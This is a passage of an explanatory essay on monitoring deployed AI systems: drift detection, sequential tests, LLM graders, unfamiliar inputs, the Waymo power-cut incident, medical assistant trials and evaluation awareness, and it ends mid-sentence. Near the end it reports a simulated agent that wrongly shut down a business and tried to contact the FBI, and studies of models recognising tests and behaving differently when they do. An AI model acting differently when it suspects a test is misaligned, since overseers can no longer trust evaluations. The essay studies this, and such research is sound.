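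The researchers inserted four types of change. Filtering removed every case in which one feature was above its median, and permutation reordered the features. The class change removed some cases of one class. The label swap, a form of concept drift, gave one class the label of another. The table shows average F1 scores for sudden changes. A score of 1 means that a detector caught every change without a false alarm.

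| Detector | Watches | Filtering | Permutation | Class change | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | errors | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | errors | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | errors | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GMA | errors | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X) | inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even detectors that received every correct answer immediately scored low. When label swaps came in gradually, SEED caught 59% of them, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. GMA caught nearly every change of every type because it raised alarms almost constantly, and only 5% to 8% of them were correct.

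ABCD(X) could not detect the label swaps because it watches only the inputs. It also missed nearly all the changes caused by filtering, even though filtering alters the inputs drastically. That second failure comes from the detector's design, so a detector that needs no labels can also miss changes that are visible in the inputs.

Shuffling also removed seasonal patterns and trends, and these could make detection harder in practice. Poenaru-Olaru kept the time order in a case study with ING Bank Netherlands, on a model that forecasts how much computing capacity the bank will need. For most series, retraining on a fixed schedule gave better forecasts than retraining when a detector signalled drift, though for some series the reverse was true. In her tests on failure prediction, some detectors that compare input distributions reduced the number of retrainings without reducing accuracy. The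 best detector depended on the dataset, so an operator has to find it by experiment.

### Testing every day

Even a good test gives false alarms if operators run it often enough. A daily test at the 5% level gives 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year when nothing has changed. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% within two weeks. A hospital running 100 of these tests would get five false alarms on an average day, and its staff would soon stop investigating them.

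The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each daily test then uses a significance level of about 0.014%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. But detecting the fall from 90% to 87% with the same power takes about 2,100 labels per test instead of 670, and the guarantee covers only that one year.

Sequential tests allow operators to check data repeatedly as they accumulate, and one way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and bets against the claim that accuracy is still at least 90%. After each labelled case, it multiplies the money by 0.13/0.10 = 1.3 if the system was wrong and by 0.87/0.90 ≈ 0.967 if it was right. At an accuracy of exactly 90%, the average factor is 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher accuracy, the monitor loses money on average. By Ville's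 inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units in a fair or losing game of this kind is at most 1 in 20. Operators who sound the alarm at 20 units can therefore check after every case with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

This protection delays detection surprisingly little if accuracy is 87% from the start, because the money then reaches 20 after about 650 to 710 labels on average. The test is slower if the system works well at first. After 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, the money has typically shrunk to about 0.014 units, and the monitor needs around 930 more labels at 87% just to get back to one unit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies betting to the error of deployed models, and *WATCH* (2025) extends it to other hypotheses an operator may want to monitor.

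*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) describes a sequential test that can supplement an ordinary dashboard. When interest rates fall, many homeowners refinance and repay their old mortgages early. A model may then predict too few early repayments even though it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and considers only which loans were repaid early. This separates a change in the overall level, which a simple adjustment can correct, from a change in the relation between the model's scores and repayment.

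Using US mortgage records, Xu first simulated how much the model's monthly AUC would vary if that relation never changed. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the actual variance in 2004–2015 and 70% in 2016–2025. The margins of error are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but a team that investigated every dip in AUC would probably have spent much of its time on dips caused by chance or by changes in the mix of loans. In the later period, the test for the overall level signalled in January 2018, but the betting test for a relation weaker than a set limit never signalled.

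Xu also ran a rule that repeatedly restarts, so that a long period of good performance doesn't delay the alarm. In April 2018, it signalled a weakening in a model frozen in 2015. The two results are compatible, because the relation can weaken without crossing the limit. Restarting gives a weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm instead of a 5% chance of ever having one.

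### A proposal for hospitals

Dolin and colleagues want tests with known error rates to become standard in medicine. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They write that monitoring is often manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. The paper covers models that predict or diagnose, but not language models.

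In Dolin and colleagues' scheme, hospitals first test whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ. If it has, they look for the patients most affected and collect labels from that group to recalibrate the model. Testing these separately avoids retraining a model because of a harmless shift. But a hospital that tested only inputs in the first stage would never reach the second after pure concept drift. The scheme includes a test for concept drift, which needs labels, so hospitals have to keep labelling some cases even when the inputs look steady.

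Tolerating a small fall also increases the number of labels needed. If a hospital accepts a fall from 90% to 88% and wants an alarm at 87%, it must distinguish 88% from 87%, which takes about 6,700 labels instead of 670. This is why Dolin and colleagues emphasize label efficiency. One suggestion is to label the most informative cases, such as those where several models disagree. These cases are harder than average, so the hospital would need to reweight them before using them to estimate overall accuracy. Another is to use an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days, in place of an outcome at 90 days. Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes add noise and can themselves become unreliable over time.

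I find the case for error rates that operators state in advance convincing, but the sample sizes show its limit.

 A small clinic may not see 670 suitable patients before the next change arrives.

### Language models and their graders

Free text complicates all three methods. A question can have many acceptable answers, so there may be no single correct answer to count errors against. Input tests require turning each text into a list of numbers first. Confidence is harder to interpret, because the probability a model gives to one wording is not the probability that the answer is right. Companies therefore often have a second language model grade the answers.

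Graders make mistakes, and these distort the result. Let θ be the true share of good answers, a the share of good answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of bad answers that it accepts. The share it accepts overall is

p = θ · a + (1 − θ) · b, which gives θ = (p − b) / (a − b).

Suppose an automatic grader accepts 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the true share of good answers falls from 90% to 87%, the accepted share falls from 88.5% to 86.6%. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 1,730 graded answers instead of 670 correctly labelled ones, which is practical because automatic grades are easy to produce.

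To use the correction, a company has to estimate a and b from answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimate with a confidence interval, and reports that a grader that is accurate enough can give more precise results than human grading alone. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the human-graded set is small, and that the correction depends on how representative that set is.

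The grader can also drift. Suppose a supplier's update makes it accept 50% of bad answers. With the true share of good answers down to 87%, the accepted share rises to 89.2%, and a correction based on the old values of a and b gives 91%. The dashboard shows an improvement even though the product is getting worse. A company can catch this by keeping a few hundred old answers with human grades and running the grader on them every week. Since the answers don't change, a lasting shift in the grades points to a change in the grader. This won't show how the grader handles new kinds of answers, so people still have to grade some fresh ones.

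## What happens when an input arrives that nobody anticipated?

Comparing this month's data with last year's can reveal gradual drift. But a deployed system also has to handle each input as it arrives, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. Suppose a program for wildlife cameras can answer only "deer" or "fox".

A photo of a white deer is a rare input of a known kind. "Deer" is still correct, and the developers can make that answer more likely by adding photos of white deer to the training data. A cow that has wandered into the forest is an input of a new kind, and both of the program's answers are wrong. A poacher might also create an input to deceive the program, by adjusting a pattern on a copy of the program until the output is "deer" and then covering his van with it. He can keep adjusting the pattern until it gets past a detector as well, so a detection rate measured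 on stray cows doesn't show how well the detector will work against him.

*Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) describes a new class as one whose probability is zero until it appears and positive afterwards. Developers therefore cannot collect an example of it beforehand, however much data they gather.

### Confident answers to strange inputs

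One might expect the program to have low confidence in its answer for a cow. To see why it may not, suppose that it estimates an animal's weight m in kilograms and converts the weight into a probability:

P(deer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − 20)/5)).

The formula gives a young deer of 30 kg an 88% probability of being a deer, an adult of 60 kg 99.97%, and a cow of 400 kg practically 100%. The cow's probability is so high because its weight is further above the 20 kg boundary between foxes and deer than any deer's. Training placed that boundary well, but the examples gave no reason to set an upper limit on a deer's weight.

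Image classifiers use many features, but their last step is similar. They compute a score zₖ for each of the n known classes and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / ( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) ).

The probabilities over the known classes always add up to 1, which leaves none for "something else". Developers can add a class with that name, but they have to supply examples for it, and they can't include animals they haven't thought of.

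### Three ways to detect an unfamiliar input

The simplest detector flags an input if the model's maximum confidence, the largest pₖ, is below a threshold. This works for an animal that looks partly like a deer and partly like a fox, but it doesn't flag the cow.

The energy score uses the scores before softmax:

E(x) = −ln( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) ).

Suppose a typical deer photo scores 8 for deer and 2 for fox, while a photo of an unknown animal scores 4 and −2. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, which is 6 for both photos, so both get 99.75% confidence. Their energies are −8.0 and −4.0, so a detector that flags anything above −6 will flag only the unknown animal. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs getting low scores overall. An unknown animal with a deer score of 12 would have a lower energy than the typical deer photo, and the detector would miss it.

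Another approach measures distance in feature space. Just before its last step, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features h(x). The developers compute the average features μₖ of each known class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new input from the nearest class is

D(x) = min over k of √[ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ) ].

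With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If deer average 60 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, a 400 kg cow is 34 standard deviations away and easy to flag. But a 60 kg goat is at distance zero, and no threshold will catch it. A network that learned to separate deer from foxes may have no feature that separates deer from goats.

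Developers set the threshold on familiar data, for instance at a level that 5% of familiar photos will exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate as long as the familiar photos stay the same. The detection rate is harder to establish because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. Developers can measure it on photos of cows and goats, but the result may not hold for inputs they didn't anticipate.

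### The base-rate problem

Suppose 1 photo in 10,000 shows an animal of a new kind, and a detector catches 95% of these at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A million photos then include 100 new animals, of which it catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900 photos, which makes 49,995 false alarms. The number of false alarms for each true one is

(0.9999 × 0.05) / (0.0001 × 0.95) ≈ 526.

At one minute per alarm, a person would need 835 hours to find 95 animals. In a test with equal numbers of familiar and new photos, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a good result on a balanced test is a poor guide to performance where new inputs are rare. To get one false alarm for each true one, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500, and a threshold that strict would usually miss many more of the new animals.

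New inputs are easier to detect when many arrive together than when one arrives alone. A camera that takes 100 familiar photos produces about five alarms. If a herd of cows moves in and appears in half the photos, the camera produces about 50, and the operators can be fairly sure that something has changed.

### Declining to answer

A system that can recognise doubtful cases can abstain by passing them to a person or a simpler procedure. Coverage is the share of cases that the system still answers itself. Developers usually raise the confidence threshold to reduce errors, but this also lowers coverage.

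Suppose a program processes 1,000 photos. It gets 14 of its 700 high-confidence answers wrong, 20 of its 200 medium-confidence answers wrong, and 40 of its 100 low-confidence answers wrong. A wrong answer costs €20, and a person can check a photo without error for €1.

| The program answers | Coverage | Errors among its answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| all photos | 100% | 7.4% | €1,480 |
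| high and medium confidence | 90% | 3.8% | €780 |
| high confidence only | 70% | 2.0% | €580 |

The cheapest policy is to hand over a photo for checking whenever the probability of an error exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error, here 1/20, or 5%. The rule works only if the estimated probabilities match real error rates, so it would not flag the cow photo, which the program labels a deer with high confidence.

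It also assumes that a check always carries the same penalty. A photo can wait until tomorrow with no added penalty, but a car in the middle of a junction can't, and its wait gets longer when other cars also need help.

### When many units ask for help at once

A fallback is the simpler behaviour, or the human, that takes over when a system can't be relied on. Fallbacks can run out of capacity. In an invented example, 20 remote helpers support 800 driverless taxis. Each request takes a helper half a minute, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes about one request an hour, so about 13 arrive each minute. The helpers are idle two-thirds of the time, and chance variation will almost never create a queue.

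Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and every car needs help after ten minutes of driving. The helpers can still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes, driving for half that time and standing still for the rest. At any moment, about 400 cars are blocking the road, although every one of them is working as designed. The company would need twice as many helpers to keep up.

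The usual staffing was more than enough when cars ran into trouble independently of each other. An unexpected event that affects many cars at once makes their problems coincide, and testing cars one at a time won't reveal this.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

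Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer. According to the filing, this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

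A dark traffic light was thus a rare but known kind of input. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days later, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not prepared for so many requests at once. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars.

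Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so dividing the total by the number of dark traffic lights would not give a failure rate.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city had documented at least four such incidents and considered that an undercount. The agency cautioned that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

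Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending the rides did not immediately clear the streets.

Emergency services had their own fallback, a Waymo telephone line for first responders. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, records Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor eventually texted the locations of stranded cars to Waymo's chief executive.

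This part should have been expected. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same line five times without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

It is hard to judge how far short the staffing fell because Waymo has not given the city the lengths of the individual stops. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had attended only to the 829 cars in the affected area, each would have had about 12. Extra agents could not have helped cars that were out of contact, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted cellular networks. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others,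 so agents may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the agents treat each car separately.

### Whether the fixes carry over to the next surprise

Waymo told the commission that it had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can now also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation, though this helps only in blackouts. Reducing requests is an efficient remedy. In the invented example, the original 20 helpers could just keep up if cars needed help every 20 minutes instead of every 10.

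San Francisco wants broader rules that would require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Waymo argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address.

Later events support the city's view. Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor then called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). It had already paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into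 flooded streets.

That detail comes from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, which also describes cars driving on in construction zones when they should have stopped. During the power cut, by contrast, cars had stopped and requested help too often for the staff available. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. After further incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that corrective actions in the spring had not prevented the incidents. More remote staff can't prevent the construction-zone failures, because a car that fails to register a hazard won't request help with it.

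A company could lower the threshold at which its cars stop, but this would bring back the false alarms and the queue. It therefore has to choose the threshold and the number of helpers together, based on the worst unexpected event affecting many cars at once that it is willing to plan for. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure.

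### Learning a new class after it appears

Waymo's engineers added the blackout marker themselves. Gheibi and Weyns tested an early method, which they call lifelong self-adaptation, that lets a system find new categories while it is running.

The test case was a simulated network of 16 battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Belgium. Every ten minutes, control software chooses among 1,296 ways to route the sensors' messages. Each option can be plotted on a chart by its estimated share of lost messages and its estimated energy use. Before release, people mark clusters of points as classes and rank them from best to worst. The software then looks for an option in the best class available. If construction work disturbs some radio links, many points can move to a part of the chart that has no class.

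The researchers added a second layer of software that checks the points every ten rounds. Using a version of the distance method, it treats a point as unfamiliar if it lies more than about three standard deviations from every known class. The software fits new classes to the unfamiliar points only when they make up at least 20% of recent points, so single odd points have no effect. This threshold avoids most of the base-rate problem. The software then shows the new classes to a human operator, who can redraw them and rank them against the old ones.

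In the main scenario, the new classes appeared after about 250 rounds. The table shows averages over the next 100 rounds. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and combines lost messages (weighted 80%) with energy use (weighted 20%).

| Classifier | Messages lost | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with all classes known and ranked | 17.65% | 0.81 |
| Lifelong self-adaptation with operator | 17.96% | 0.80 |
| Lifelong self-adaptation without operator | 38.04% | 0.58 |

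Detecting the new classes did not help unless an operator ranked them. Without that ranking, the software could not determine whether a new class was better or worse than the old ones, and it performed like a system that had never detected them. The researchers concluded that operator feedback is essential. Average utility across all scenarios was 0.79 with an operator and 0.68 without. In about half of the scenarios, the new classes posed little difficulty and even a fixed classifier did well.

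The "operator" in these experiments was a script that applied a fixed order of preference, so its feedback was always prompt and correct. The results show how much correct feedback helps, but not whether a person would supply it in time. The method is also slow. Ten rounds take 100 minutes, which is acceptable for campus sensors but too long for a case like Waymo's, where a surge in requests led to a suspension of service in less than an hour.

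### Language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task in steps by calling software tools, such as email or a payment system. It has no fixed list of answers, so it can respond to a situation nobody planned for by checking the facts or asking a person. But it can also invent an explanation and act on it.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine business to run over a long period. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than a human tester. Yet every model had runs that went off course, and the models rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It eventually declared the business closed instead of waiting for the goods, which the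 simulation did not allow for. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as a crime and tried to contact the FBI.

These breakdowns showed no clear relation to when the model's context filled up, so running out of working memory doesn't seem to explain them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents fail this way. Such a failure is harder for an operator to catch than a car that stops and requests help, because the agent keeps working and each step looks ordinary.

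## How well do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

An agent that goes wrong in the field is hard to catch if each of its steps looks ordinary, so developers try to find such failures before release. But in a large study of medical chat assistants, the usual tests didn't predict how well the systems would do in use, or even which tasks they would handle well and which badly. Tests could still have shown the difference between tasks if scores had always fallen by about the same amount in the field.

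### A randomised study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

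The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three of the groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list.

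For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who had used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Command R+ scored lowest on conditions when tested alone and highest in conversation, although the conversation scores have margins of error of about six points either way.

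In the transcripts, information got lost in both directions between users and the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

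Participants also failed to carry good suggestions into their final answers. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models' inconsistency made the task harder. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

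Two tests without human participants predicted these results poorly. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten trials or in none.

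A test that is too optimistic can still be useful if it is optimistic by the same amount everywhere. If simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people would too, and the slope of people's scores against simulated patients' scores would be 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for the conditions, all with wide margins of error. For the conditions, the simulation gave no indication of where people would struggle.

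The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and people who are really ill may try harder or panic. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users will. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a more recent evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and others. In more than half of emergency cases, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. When family or friends played down the symptoms, advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The newer product's advice therefore still depended on how people described the illness, as it did with the models in the trial.

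Reiter concludes in *AI for Healthcare* that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but can't identify good ones. This fits the trial. A model that can name the condition from a complete description may still not help someone who gives it half the facts, but one that can't is unlikely to help.

### Two deployments that did help

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians have to read a red warning before they continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The tool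 avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

Penda could not have learned much of what made the tool useful by testing the model alone. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but in testing, clinicians had often already explained the plan by then and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, which risked teaching clinicians to ignore red warnings.

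A randomised trial involving some of the same researchers then tested almost the same tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without it and analysed 9,347 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and more often rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

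After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate reverses direction, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal is probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The researchers put the effect between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. The tool improved the care that clinicians recorded, but it is still unclear whether it improved patients' health.

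Clinicians often did not follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

The evidence from breast cancer screening in Sweden is stronger. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomised 105,934 women. In one group, software assigned each image to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every image without the software. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. According to Lund University's *AI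 support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance, but did not establish a decrease. The higher detection rate comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm.

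In both deployments, trained staff supplied the inputs in a standard form and used the system at a fixed point in their work. In Bean and colleagues' trial, users had to decide what to tell the model and how to interpret its reply. That may explain much of the difference, although the tasks and systems also differed.

Better models don't always help users more. Reiter cites two studies of software that drafts medical notes. In 2022, the software cut the time doctors spent writing reports by 9%. A 2025 study found a 9.5% reduction for the best product it examined, although language models had improved greatly in between. Reiter suggests that a more accurate draft may save little extra time if doctors still have to check it carefully.

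### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

Average scores say little about failures that are rare but serious. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

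If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the bound rises to 4.74/n, and the same claim takes about 47,000 trials.

Penda audited 100 random cases during the early use of its first version. One lacked enough information to judge, and the reviewers found no unsafe advice in the other 99. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the advice could still have been unsafe. In Agweyu and colleagues' later trial, the panel judged 1.1% of the advice in red warnings clearly unsafe and inappropriate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tool had changed and the panel looked only at red warnings. But if 1.1% of advice were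 unsafe, an audit of 99 cases would have a one in three chance of finding no unsafe advice.

A strict test also rejects good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses is twice as good as required, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would have to fail less than once in about 134,000 uses.

All these figures assume independent trials, which are rare in the field. Suppose 300 people each have 100 conversations with a chat assistant, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer only to people who phrase their questions in a certain way. Each person then triggers the failure either every time or never. The 30,000 conversations therefore count as only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

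Usually the dependence is partial. Survey statisticians describe its effect on an average with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. In the Kenyan trial, each clinician saw about 91 of the patients. With an assumed correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, so the 9,347 patients give about as much information as 4,900 independent ones.

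Dependence can also come from the software, because all copies have the same faults, or from a shared event such as the San Francisco power cut. Robotaxi trips on ordinary days, however many, would not have covered the power cut.

### Tests that a model recognises

The rule of three also applies only if the system behaves in the test as it does in use. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This undermines a test if the model behaves differently when it detects one.

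In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and longer tasks. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study did best.

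These values depend on how researchers choose the records and questions. Every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores and could change the ranking. The records of real use came from public collections, which probably differ from any company's traffic. Models might also answer the questions dishonestly, which nobody has yet tested. The most important limitation is that Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked. A model may never consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or may do so without changing its behaviour.

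The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tried. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an apparently contrary result by Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. Both results can be true, because an explicit note is a much stronger signal than a model's passing suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

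A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning isn't enough to rule this out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. Researchers can sometimes use such signals to correct for the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators of commercial models usually can't do this because they have no access to the internals.

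A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model misbehaves at some rate when it takes a situation for real, and never when it takes it for a test. If it recognises a share r of tests and mistakes a share s of real cases for tests, then

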